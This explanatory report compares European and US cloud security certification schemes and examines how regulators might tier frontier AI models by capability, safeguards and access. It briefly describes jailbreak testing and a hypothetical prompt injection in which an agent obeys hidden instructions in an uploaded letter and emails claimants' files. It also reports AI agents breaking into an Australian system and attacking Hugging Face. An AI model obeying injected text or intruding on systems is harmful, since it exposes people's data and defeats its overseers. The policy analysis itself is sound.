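Neither the revised Cybersecurity Act nor the cloud law can take effect until the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agree on its text. The cloud law was still at an early stage in late 2026. On November 11, Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026) covered the presentation in Parliament of a report on the law. Two weeks later, LeMagIT's *CADA Act* (2026) warned that the draft's advantage for European providers might disappear from the final version.

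### SecNumCloud's single level

France set its own standard without waiting for the EU. The current version, 3.2, is ANSSI's *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022). An earlier version had separate requirements for each level, but ANSSI dropped the "advanced" level, and a service now either passes or fails. The provider chooses which kinds of service to submit and must meet every requirement that applies to them.

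The standard follows the structure of ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and adds requirements for areas such as staff vetting, encryption, the separation of customers' data, physical security and incident response. Providers must store and process customer data in the EU and administer the service from there. Support staff may work elsewhere if the provider controls and supervises their access from within the EU. Customers can cancel without penalty if the service loses its qualification.

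Version 3.2 added the protection from non-EU law. The provider must have its registered office, central administration and main establishment in a member state. No single shareholder based outside the EU may hold more than 24% of the capital or votes, and such shareholders may not hold more than 39% together:

each non-EU share ≤ 24%, and the sum of non-EU shares ≤ 39%

A company with two American investors at 19% each, or 38% in total, would pass. If each bought another 1%, both would still be under the individual limit, but the total of 40% would disqualify the company. Outside shareholders also may not hold a veto by contract or statute, or appoint most of the board, however small their stake. These limits are easy to check but are only a rough measure of influence. For example, a foreign customer that provides most of a company's income could have more power over it than a shareholder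 with 25%.

ANSSI says SecNumCloud qualification is intended for data whose exposure would have significant consequences, but it does not cover classified defense information, and health data is subject to further rules. ANSSI also acknowledges that the qualification offers contractual promises, but no strong technical guarantee, that the provider cannot read customers' data. Customers who want stronger protection must encrypt the data and keep the keys.

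A single demanding level gives companies no credit for meeting only some of its requirements. LNE sells a two-step "Cloud Security Pass" that lets providers show partial progress toward the SecNumCloud requirements. But a single level is easier to write into law. A 2024 French law required state bodies to protect especially sensitive data from foreign governments when they used commercial clouds. Under the April 2026 decree, officials handling the kinds of state data it covers only have to check whether a service has qualified.

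### S3NS: American technology under French control

The ownership limits allow foreign technology. S3NS, which ANSSI qualified in December 2025, belongs to the French defense and technology group Thales but runs its service on Google's cloud software.

Under the standard, a foreign supplier in Google's position must have no technical means of obtaining customers' data or any technical records, such as logs, that contain information about customers. The provider, in this case S3NS, must also be able to keep the service going, either with its own skills or with help available from at least two other companies. Google would therefore be unable to obtain a French ministry's files even if a US court ordered it to hand them over. If the US government ordered Google to end its support, S3NS should be able to keep the service running, although this would get harder as new flaws appeared in Google's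 software and Google no longer fixed them.

S3NS might do less well on the EU's scale. It could plausibly reach level 3 if Google counted only as a software supplier, not as a subcontractor helping to run the service. Level 4 would be much harder, because the provider would have to show that no foreign company controls the development of its software. SecNumCloud's single level therefore allows a dependence on foreign-controlled software that the EU's top level is designed to exclude.

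A government could try the same arrangement with a frontier model by having a local company run a foreign developer's weights. The developer could not read officials' questions or switch off that copy, but it would still have decided how the model behaves. Auditors can learn much less from billions of weights than from source code. The model would also fall behind within months if the developer stopped sending new versions.

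### Two services that one scale cannot rank

Suppose that EUCS comes into force as a purely technical scheme and two companies want to host a hospital group's records. Atlantic belongs to a US company. Its data centers and staff are in the EU, it has a "high" certificate, and it has taken the measures against foreign interference that level 2 requires. Loire is French-owned and employs only EU citizens. It has a "substantial" certificate and meets the other tests for level 3, but lacks some of the security measures that SecNumCloud requires.

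| Scheme | Atlantic | Loire | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUCS | High | Substantial | Atlantic |
| Union assurance levels | 2 | 3 | Loire |
| SecNumCloud | Fails on ownership | Fails on security measures | Neither |

None of the schemes is wrong. Atlantic is better at keeping out criminals and Loire is better protected from foreign orders, so neither is clearly better overall. To rank them, someone has to decide how much protection from hackers is worth giving up for protection from a foreign government.

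The right choice depends on the customer. Ransomware is a familiar danger for hospitals, so the hospital group might sensibly prefer Atlantic. A trade ministry in a dispute with Washington might prefer Loire. But if the government had assigned hospital records to level 3, the group could not choose Atlantic unless one of the exceptions applied. It could look for a third provider with both a "high" certificate and European owners, but it might not find one it could afford.

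### What this means for an AI tier

A tier for frontier models could easily mix three risks: that users misuse the model, that somebody steals it, and that a foreign government controls access to it. The form of deployment can reduce one of these risks while increasing another. A European regulator might rate three ways of deploying the same capable American model as follows:

| | Misuse | Theft | Foreign control |
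|---|---|---|---|
| The developer hosts it, with strong safeguards | Low | Low | High |
| A European company hosts it, with the same safeguards | Low | Moderate | Low |
| The developer publishes the weights | High | Nothing left to steal | Low |

Under the high-water mark, the first and third options would both be rated High, for opposite reasons. Publishing the weights would solve the foreign control problem, since any government could run its own copy, but would also let anyone remove the safeguards. An official who saw only "High" would not know whether to ask for tighter access or for a local copy. Averaging the scores would be worse, since the published weights might get a middling grade because of their low score for foreign control, even though nobody could recall them.

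A regulator would do better to publish separate findings and attach a different consequence to each. The misuse finding could limit who gets access and in what form, while the theft finding could set the security required wherever a copy of the weights is held. National control matters most to organizations that would be disrupted if the model stopped working, so the finding on control could limit which public services may depend on the model. It should not affect whether the public may use the model, because a model that can help design a pathogen is equally dangerous whoever owns the developer. If local ownership counted toward a single tier, a domestic company could use it to offset weak safeguards.

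## What cloud assessors check and what they have missed

In cloud certification, independent assessors gather the evidence for a tier by comparing a provider's written description of its service with what they find when they examine it. This works well for catching departures from a known rule, but less well when no rule covers the fault or when the provider cannot explain its own system. The US government has had both problems with Microsoft.

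### Following one rule through an assessment

Suppose the company behind the benefits agency's case-management service has a rule that it must close departing administrators' accounts within 24 hours. An assessor could come across this rule at almost every stage of the assessment.

The provider first draws a boundary around the systems the assessor will examine. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires the boundary to include everything likely to handle federal customers' data or to affect that data's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The provider's staff directory belongs inside the boundary, even though it contains no claimants' files, if the login system uses it to identify who has left, because an error there could let a former administrator read those files. If the provider leaves the directory out, the assessor may never examine it.

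The assessor then reads the provider's documents. According to *Cloud Security* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, the main document in the traditional FedRAMP process is a system security plan, which covers the security requirements and the controls for meeting them. The plan for this service might say that the login system closes accounts automatically.

Interviews can reveal exceptions that the plan omits. An administrator might mention that contractors are not in the directory, so a manager has to close their accounts by hand. FedRAMP tells assessors to test such explanations through their own research and technical review.

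FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires two kinds of technical check and warns assessors not to settle for documents or screenshots. Assessors must verify that a measure exists, for example by reading the code that closes the accounts of people who leave. They must also validate that it works, for example by checking whether anyone who has left can still log in. A provider could pass the first check and fail the second if the code existed but had stopped running.

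Checking every record by hand may take too long, so the rules allow representative samples if the provider documents and explains them. The assessor might pick 25 people who left during the past year and compare each person's departure date with when their account closed.

A vulnerability scan automatically compares the service's software and settings with a list of known flaws. It might find that the login software needs a security update, but it would probably miss a former contractor's account, because an open account with a valid password looks normal. In *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026), FedRAMP therefore expects providers to combine scans with other techniques, such as penetration tests and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws).

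Penetration testers might obtain the contractor's old password and use it to reach the claimants' files. That would show how much damage the lapse could do, which neither the scan nor the sample reveals. But testers work for a limited time, and a real attacker may find a route they missed.

Finally, the assessor reports the findings. In the traditional process, the provider then draws up a plan of action and milestones, which lists the open weaknesses and how the provider will deal with them. The 2026 rules no longer require a separate assessment report. Instead, the assessor's findings go into the provider's own security record, and the provider may reformat them but not change their substance. Under Rev5, the next assessment must cover every control that had a negative finding in the last one. A service can be certified with weaknesses still open, so an official who looks only at the certificate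 would not learn about the contractors' accounts.

### What the higher tiers add

Under FedRAMP Rev5, assessors check about 30 controls each year at Class B, 80 at Class C and 100 at Class D. The yearly checks include penetration testing at all three classes. At Classes C and D, the testers must be independent, and the provider must also run red team exercises, which simulate an attack to see whether the organization's defenders notice and respond. Class D adds yearly checks on matters such as insider threats and real-time alerts when logging fails.

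Controls outside the yearly list need an independent check only once every three years, although FedRAMP recommends checking all of them every time. At Class D, a provider can have about 300 controls assessed in rotation. If one failed the week after its check, an assessor might not look at it again for almost three years. Under 20x, by contrast, assessors examine every Key Security Indicator each year at Classes B, C and D.

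The EU's levels differ in method as well as in the amount of work. In the example, an evaluator at the basic level might only read the rule about departing staff, one at the substantial level would try to log in with a closed account, and one at the high level would look for any way around the login system.

SecNumCloud has a single level, so its process adds depth in stages. LSTI describes four milestones:

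| Milestone | What happens |
|---|---|
| M0 | ANSSI reviews the application, including the service's maturity, its scope and its protection from foreign law |
| M1 | The assessor plans the methods, schedule and targets of the audit, and ANSSI approves the plan |
| M2 | The assessor audits the documents, visits the data centers and operations centers, and runs penetration tests |
| M3 | The assessor presents its report, and ANSSI decides once the provider has dealt with any failures |

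A qualified service then has an audit every year until its three-year term ends.

Because ANSSI approves the plan before testing starts, it can settle early what evidence it will need. It also publishes a grid of minimum checks for each requirement, where assessors record their findings and supporting evidence. LSTI, which previously used its own grid, found that ANSSI's takes more audit time. Publishing the grid also lets applicants prepare for the known checks and neglect everything else. However, assessors without such guidance may not know when to stop testing. According to FedRAMP (2026), assessors in its 20x Moderate pilot were unsure how deep and broad their testing should be.

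### A check on one day and a check over a period

An assessor who looks at the list of active accounts on June 1 might find that none belongs to a former employee. But the provider could have ignored its rule about closing former employees' accounts all year, then closed 40 of them on May 31. To find out whether the rule worked, the assessor needs a year of departure dates and account closing times. The reports that accounting firms produce differ in the same way: a Type I report covers controls on a single date, and a Type II report covers how they worked over a period.

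FedRAMP's 2026 rules call for both kinds of evidence. An applicant's package must show the state of the service as the provider checked it within the previous seven days, which is close to a snapshot. The months of past results expected at Classes C and D cover a period. Programs cannot continuously query things that are not machines, such as written procedures. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) requires providers to check these at least every three months.

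FedRAMP also lets an assessor update an assessment that is no more than nine months old by reviewing only what has changed since then. This saves money, but it depends on the provider having a complete list of its changes.

### What a sample can miss

Suppose that 5% of the departure records break the 24-hour rule and that the assessor picks records at random from a large set. Each record has a 95% chance of being clean. The chance that two are both clean is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. For 25 records, it is:

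0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28

The assessor would therefore miss every violation about 28% of the time. In general, if a share *p* of the records break the rule and the assessor examines *n* records, the chance of finding no violations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table shows this chance for several sample sizes.

| Share of records that break the rule | 25 records | 60 records | 300 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
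| 5% | 28% | 5% | Under 1% |
| 1% | 78% | 55% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 94% | 74% |

A clean sample of 25 records is limited evidence of compliance. Even if 11% of the records broke the rule, a random sample of that size would contain no violations about one time in 20. The chance of missing violations is higher if the provider picks the records, or if all the violations are in an office that the sample leaves out.

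Whether checking a sample is enough depends on how much harm one violation can do. A few late account closures may be tolerable, in which case a sample that catches widespread neglect is good enough. But suppose a provider has 1,000 cryptographic keys, and one of them could open every customer's mailbox. A random sample of 25 keys would miss that key 97.5% of the time. For risks like this, an assessor needs a complete inventory or an automated check of every item.

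### The 2023 Exchange Online intrusion

In May and June 2023, hackers whom investigators linked to the Chinese government used one such key to read email held by Microsoft. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), written by a panel of US officials and private experts. The hackers got into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

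When someone logs in to a cloud service, its identity system issues a token, a temporary digital pass, and signs it with a secret key so that other parts of the service can verify it. The hackers had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, so they could forge tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let the hackers use it to get into business and government mailboxes too.

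Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. But after a large outage that year, it stopped replacing such keys by hand, and it had no automatic system to replace them. The State Department discovered the break-in because its security staff had written an alert that used detailed access logs, which were available only to customers who paid for a premium service. When the review came out, Microsoft had investigated 46 hypotheses but still did not know how or when the hackers got the key.

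In principle, an assessor could have found several of these weaknesses beforehand:

| Weakness | A check that might have revealed it |
|---|---|
| An old key remained valid | A list of every signing key, with its age and retirement date |
| Business email accepted a consumer key | A test that presented a consumer token to a business mailbox |
| Microsoft did not detect tokens that it had never issued | A test with a forged token |
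| Microsoft lacked the logs to trace the theft | A review of which logs covered the key system and how long Microsoft kept them |

But assessors test against requirements, and the Board found that government compliance rules did not consistently require sound practices for managing keys or issuing tokens. Other large providers had stronger protections. Google, for example, kept a record of many of the tokens it issued, so it could reject a token it had not issued. A provider could have met the rules with or without that protection.

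The boundary may also have mattered. A narrow boundary around a government email service could leave out the consumer login system, even though a key from that system could open government mailboxes. FedRAMP's current rule would include such a system because it affects the confidentiality of federal data, but only if the provider recognized that the two systems were connected, and Microsoft had intended them to be separate.

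The Board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It also criticized the company for leaving a mistaken explanation of the theft on its website for six months. Microsoft had told the Board that the errors were "not material." The company cooperated fully with the review. It had already fixed the flaw and replaced its signing keys, and had announced a wider security program in November 2023.

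The recommendations for FedRAMP included periodic reassessment of older certifications, especially for widely used services, and special expert reviews after high-impact events. The yearly Rev5 lists for Classes C and D include the control on managing cryptographic keys, but the Class B list does not. An assessor who checked that control would still have to ask whether one key could open accounts it was never meant for.

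### How GCC High got its certificate

Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High, or GCC High, is a set of office services for sensitive government data. Its reviewers knew what to ask for but could not get a satisfactory answer. The news organization ProPublica reconstructed the review from internal memos, emails, meeting minutes and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

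The Justice Department authorized GCC High for its own use in early 2020, after an outside assessor examined it. The application reached FedRAMP that April. FedRAMP's reviewers asked for diagrams showing where data traveled between servers and where Microsoft encrypted and decrypted it. When Microsoft objected that this was too difficult for the whole product, the reviewers suggested starting with email. Microsoft eventually sent a paper on its encryption strategy, but it did not show where on the route encryption began and ended.

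By October 2023, FedRAMP had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 detailed technical sessions. It still lacked the diagrams, and its interim director told Microsoft that the company would have to start again. At a meeting that December, the Justice Department's chief information officer sided with Microsoft.

A new FedRAMP director restarted the review in 2024 with a different team, which set aside the argument over diagrams and looked at other evidence. The team got through only two of the product's many services. It found problems with how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture." FedRAMP still certified GCC High on December 26, 2024, subject to conditions and with a cover report warning of unknown risks. The team explained in its summary that a refusal would affect several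 agencies that already used the product.

Microsoft and Kratos dispute parts of this account. Microsoft told ProPublica that it had supplied "comprehensive documentation," that it never received the team's final criticisms, and that it has since met FedRAMP's conditions. Microsoft representative John Bergin said that because FedRAMP had no standard for the drawings, something was always missing. Former reviewers said that two assessors hired by Microsoft, Coalfire and Kratos, privately admitted they could not get the information they needed to assess the product properly. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet and says Microsoft submitted every required diagram. Coalfire did not respond to written questions. The Justice Department declined to comment. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP, did not answer questions about GCC High but said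 the program now has stronger oversight.

Bergin's complaint has some merit. If FedRAMP had agreed on the form of the evidence before the assessment, as ANSSI does, it might have avoided years of argument. But FedRAMP did give Microsoft a template, and its reviewers said that Amazon and Google routinely supplied this level of detail. Some of the harshest quotations come from unnamed people, but the interim director's email and the second team's written summary support the main finding. GCC High may well be secure, but FedRAMP certified it even though its reviewers could not tell whether it was.

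A later discovery showed how much reviewers depend on what a provider writes down. The Justice Department barred non-US citizens from helping to maintain its systems. Microsoft used engineers based in China to service GCC High, but did not mention foreign engineers in the security plan it gave the department. An assessor who checked only the measures in the plan would have had no reason to ask about them. Microsoft says it told Justice officials about the engineers before 2020, and it has since ended the practice in government systems.

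The certificate left each agency to judge the remaining risk. The White House said in 2024 that FedRAMP must be able to analyze and validate providers' claims, but GSA described a narrower job to ProPublica, which was to make sure agencies have enough information to judge the risk. Agencies may not have the staff to make that judgment. GAO examined eight cloud systems at four agencies in 2026 and found that the agencies had fully carried out continuous monitoring for only three.

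An AI regulator could end up in the same position if it let a developer deploy a model before the evidence was complete. By the time its reviewers reached a conclusion, hospitals and government departments might depend on the model, and refusing approval would disrupt them.

### What certification costs and how long it takes

Eight cloud providers gave GAO estimates of what they spent seeking FedRAMP approval from 2020 through 2022. The estimates ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million and totaled about $12.4 million. Agencies that sponsored a service mostly estimated their own costs at $69,000 to $400,000 each, though the full range was about $12,000 to $706,000.

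These numbers are hard to compare. One provider's figure of about $367,000 covered only the assessor. A small business that reported $3 million also included its own labor, contractors and infrastructure changes. Five of the 13 providers GAO chose gave no cost figures.

Agencies can reuse a certification, which spreads its cost. In April 2023 there were 300 certified services, and the 24 largest agencies were using them under 1,478 authorizations, or about five per service. The cost of certification would be small for a company that trains frontier models, but it could keep a small cloud provider out of the federal market.

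FedRAMP approvals took more than a year on average in 2024, according to GSA (2025). GCC High spent four years and eight months in the process. By July 2025, FedRAMP had completed 114 approvals in that fiscal year, more than twice the previous year's total. Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025) reported GSA's new estimate of about five weeks per approval. FedRAMP (2025) said that it had cleared its backlog of traditional applications and that its final review took less than 30 days. A provider may still need many months to prepare its service before the approval process begins.

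The improvement may have come from automation removing paperwork that added little, or from reviewers looking less closely. FedRAMP has only about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, and former workers told ProPublica that it had become little more than a rubber stamp. The number of approvals would rise in either case, so it cannot show which explanation is correct.

A better measure would be whether certified services suffer fewer breaches, but a simple comparison could mislead in either direction. Companies that seek certification may already have had better security than their competitors. They may also attract more capable attackers once they hold government data, and they have to report incidents that other companies could keep quiet.

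Researchers might be able to run a fairer test using FedRAMP's old backlog, by comparing services that applied at about the same time but waited different lengths of time, as long as the wait did not depend on their security. This comparison would still miss part of the effect, because applicants have to put most of their controls in place before they apply. Serious breaches are also rare, so the study would need many services to detect a difference.

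### OpenAI's FedRAMP certificate

Cloud security certification already applies to some frontier AI services. OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 that it had received a FedRAMP 20x Moderate authorization for ChatGPT Enterprise, its chat service for organizations, and for the API Platform, which lets programmers build OpenAI's models into their own software. Federal agencies could use GPT-5.5, then among OpenAI's most powerful models, through the approved service.

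The certificate came soon after FedRAMP piloted 20x at the Moderate level from November 2025 to the end of March 2026. FedRAMP received 14 qualifying submissions and had authorized the first group and six more providers by the day of OpenAI's announcement.

FedRAMP's security indicators cover areas such as user accounts, change logs, network traffic, encryption and incident response. OpenAI gives agencies the supporting evidence and explains what the assessment covered and which security tasks remain the agencies' responsibility. Each agency still decides whether to authorize its own use. The announcement mentions no tests of dangerous capabilities or of whether users can get around the model's safeguards.

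That is consistent with FedRAMP's purpose. The boundary rule concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of federal customers' data. If a user asks the model for help with a pathogen, the answer could be dangerous without exposing or altering any government file. Someone reviewing the risk of misuse would have to ask different questions about the same parts of the service:

| Part of the service | Question for a cloud assessor | Question about misuse |
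|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Can each federal user reach only what their job requires? | Can someone planning an attack open an account? |
| Logs | Does the provider record changes to the service? | Does anyone look for signs of dangerous use? |
| Data handling | Does the provider encrypt agencies' files and prompts? | Can the model supply dangerous knowledge that is in no customer's files? |
| Penetration tests | Can an outsider break in? | Can a paying customer talk the model out of refusing? |

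The two sets of questions overlap where the model's behavior could endanger an agency's data. Suppose a claimant uploads a letter containing hidden instructions, and an agent reading it obeys them and emails other claimants' files to a stranger. That would breach confidentiality, so a cloud assessor would have good reason to test for it. The assessor would have much less reason to test whether the agent might break into someone else's system, as an OpenAI agent did in Australia, because the data at risk there belonged to another government.

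The certificate also provides limited assurance against theft of the model. OpenAI has to protect the systems that serve federal customers, but the boundary rule does not require an assessor to examine a separate research system that handles no federal data and cannot affect the government service. If that system holds a copy of the same weights, a thief could steal the model from it without accessing the certified service.

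## What would set the tier for a frontier model

A regulator could set a frontier model's tier by the computing power used to train it, the developer's size, what the model can do, how strong its safeguards are, how people get access to it, and who those people are. It can't rate the model by the files it will hold, as an agency does with a cloud system. Lawmakers or developers already use all six criteria, but a regulator who relies on only one can misjudge the model.

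### Computing power and company size

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words in the training text) takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

Under the EU's AI Act, the presumption of systemic risk begins just above that, at 10²⁵. The category is for general-purpose models that roughly match or exceed the most advanced ones. A developer whose model passes the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can change the threshold or add a model from below it, for example because of the model's test results or number of business users. Developers of these models must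 test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. But the category has only one level, and it doesn't determine who may use a model.

American lawmakers set the compute threshold ten times higher than the EU did. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares laws in California and New York, a bill that the Illinois legislature passed in 2026, and a bipartisan draft of a federal Great American AI Act. All of them cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would pose systemic risk under EU law but would not count as a frontier model in California.

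A compute threshold is a reasonable way to decide which models to test, but a poor way to decide what their developers may do with them. Compute is easy to calculate, and a developer can predict it before training starts, but it doesn't measure what a model can do. Another 2 trillion tokens would take the model in the example over the EU threshold without making it noticeably more dangerous. Developers also keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, notes that advances in reasoning can bring out new capabilities with less training than before. A small model can also gain abilities with little compute by training on a larger model's answers. The federal draft partly accounts for such changes by having officials recommend each year, from 2028, whether to update its definitions.

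Lawmakers usually measure a developer's size by its revenue. The federal draft would apply only to developers with more than $50 million in gross revenue, while the state laws use revenue only to single out "large" developers. Revenue is a fair guide to whether a company can afford an audit, but it doesn't reliably show how dangerous the company's models are. A start-up with rich investors and no sales could train a very capable model, and the federal draft's rules for developers would not apply to it.

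### What the model can do

Testing for dangerous capabilities comes closest to measuring the danger itself. Testers give the model tasks that resemble the steps of an attack. OpenAI starts with automated tests and can add longer studies, such as laboratory experiments or work with outside experts. Its testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best tools available, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. If the company plans to release the weights, the testers may also retrain the model as an attacker would.

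*Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests that led OpenAI to rate GPT-6 Astra "Critical," the top level on its scale for cyber capability. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI made a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August 2026. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It broke out of the browser to run commands on the computer, and it gave an ordinary user's account full control of the operating system.

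According to Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*, a June 2026 executive order directed US agencies to develop a classified test of cyber capability. Any test can miss an ability, so OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

### Safeguards, access and users

Developers measure safeguards by attacking them. OpenAI tested both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into helping with something it should refuse. Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. These figures help compare the two models but don't measure an attacker's chance of success, which rises if the attacker keeps rephrasing a request and falls if the developer uses filters and account monitoring. The figures also depend on which tricks the testers knew.

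The form of access is easier to verify, since an assessor can read the contracts and see whether the weights are online. OpenAI's framework calls for a new assessment if the company releases a model's weights, lets customers retrain it, or adds major features that make the old assessment inapplicable. But a smaller audience doesn't always mean less danger, because developers often give small groups a version with weaker safeguards, and anyone who steals the weights can ignore the access rules.

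Vetting users can make up for weaker safeguards. In its 2024 plans, Anthropic (2026) proposed judging partners by their trustworthiness and the benefits of their work. It called this vetting a "compensating control," a term that FedRAMP also uses. OpenAI also tightens safeguards for accounts that seem risky, by having Astra refuse a wider range of their requests. But a trustworthy company can still have a dishonest employee or a stolen password, and a hospital's only security engineer may find it harder to prove she is trustworthy than a large contractor would.

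### How developers link capabilities to safeguards

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards that become due when a model has them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's framework has a similar pair:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
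| Lower threshold | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | "High": the model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats |
| What becomes due | Filters, vetting of users who are exempt from them, jailbreak testing and better security | Safeguards against misuse before outside release, and better security |
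| Upper threshold | A well-funded team could use the model in place of one of a few hundred top specialists to develop a new weapon | "Critical": the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can run the whole production process with lab equipment |
| What becomes due | Protections at least as strong, covering more uses | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

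Like the EU's levels for cloud services, these thresholds depend on the kind of attacker. They also need a fixed baseline, because a model might be dangerous even if it adds little to what last year's models could do. OpenAI compares the help a model gives with the help available from 2021 tools. For its upper threshold, Anthropic uses a hypothetical world in which the best AI models are those of 2023.

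Both companies also have thresholds for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic has another for models that could sabotage important work, and OpenAI has two for cyber attacks. The lower cyber threshold requires safeguards before OpenAI's own staff can use a model on a large scale, so it covers internal use as well as release.

These frameworks promise less than they used to. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds or had the required safeguards, or temporary measures if those weren't ready. The current policy, in effect since July 8, 2026, separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would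 set the pace. It still promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. It would also delay a model that could automate AI research if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one.

OpenAI's original 2023 framework allowed it to release only models that scored "medium" or lower after safeguards. The current version, from April 2025, has no such limit. OpenAI can release a model at the High level once its leaders decide that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. They may also relax the safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the competitor, and doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. The 2025 version also dropped persuasion from the capabilities it tracks, although OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document about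 complying with the law, has risk tiers for harmful manipulation.

Astra was the first real test of the Critical level. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and held back some larger training runs for longer. It then decided that Astra's safeguards were good enough and released the model broadly on September 3, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). In practice, "Critical" meant a delay and stronger safeguards. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It announced a revision on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published more than three weeks after Astra's release, described a framework for the company's new training practices as still in progress.

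The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds "critical capability levels." They cover biological and other weapons, cyber attacks, manipulation, AI research and the risk that a model undermines human control. Before the company releases a model that has reached one of these levels, its staff review a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An earlier 2025 version said that Google's use of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

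All three companies have therefore allowed themselves to do less if their competitors do less. A government rule that covered every developer in its territory would weaken that reason for doing less, though it would not cover foreign competitors. Anthropic writes that third parties should ideally decide whose safety arguments are adequate, and OpenAI has called for mandatory national rules based on capability.

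A regulator could borrow the thresholds but would have to add rules about evidence. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the 2025 version for not stating how much assurance its safeguards need. The Dukakis Institute objects that OpenAI invented the scale, set the threshold and did the assessment for the Astra rating, so outsiders can't tell whether "Critical" corresponds to anything at another developer.

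### One model with two sets of permissions

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model. Its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes Fable as generally available with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

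Anthropic introduced this arrangement in June with version 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, that was not capable enough to complete the dangerous ones. Anthropic reported that these handoffs happened in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes included harmless requests. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure companies got Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted. According to the website i-SCOOP, Anthropic also planned to give approved biologists the model without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber ones still on.

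The tier would have to attach to each deployment, with its own safeguards and users, rather than to the model. Fable and Mythos have the same training compute, developer and underlying abilities, so a tier attached to the model would be the same for both. If a regulator made that tier strict enough for Mythos, the public might lose Fable, while a tier loose enough for Fable would let anyone get the model without its cyber safeguards. The biology program suggests that the permission should also list safeguards by subject, since a biologist doesn't need help with hacking.

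Some requirements should still depend on the model itself. A thief who copied the weights would get the same file whether Anthropic sold it as Fable or as Mythos, so the security around the weights should match what the model can do without safeguards.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to offer one model in three ways: to vetted partners, to the general public as a hosted service, and as released weights. Assessors rate its cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks from 0 to 5. Loss of control means the model itself causes harm by acting against the wishes of the people in charge of it. Each step on the scale represents ten times the expected harm of the one below. The numbers are illustrative.

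The assessors start with what the model could do without safeguards. They then subtract steps for limits on access and for safeguards they have verified, and apply the high-water mark:

remaining risk = capability − access credit − safeguard credit

tier = max(cyber, biological, loss of control)

| Deployment | Cyber | Biological | Loss of control | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted partners | 5 − 3 − 0 = 2 | 4 − 2 − 2 = 0 | 3 − 0 − 1 = 2 | **2** |
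| General hosted access | 5 − 0 − 2 = 3 | 4 − 0 − 2 = 2 | 3 − 0 − 1 = 2 | **3** |
| Released weights | 5 − 0 − 0 = 5 | 4 − 0 − 0 = 4 | 3 − 0 − 0 = 3 | **5** |

The vetted partners are security companies that need the model to look for flaws, so the developer turns off the cyber safeguards for them and relies on the vetting. The biology filters stay on. Vetting gets no credit for reducing the risk of loss of control, because checking a company's record doesn't change what the model might do by itself. A monitor that stops suspicious actions gets one step of credit.

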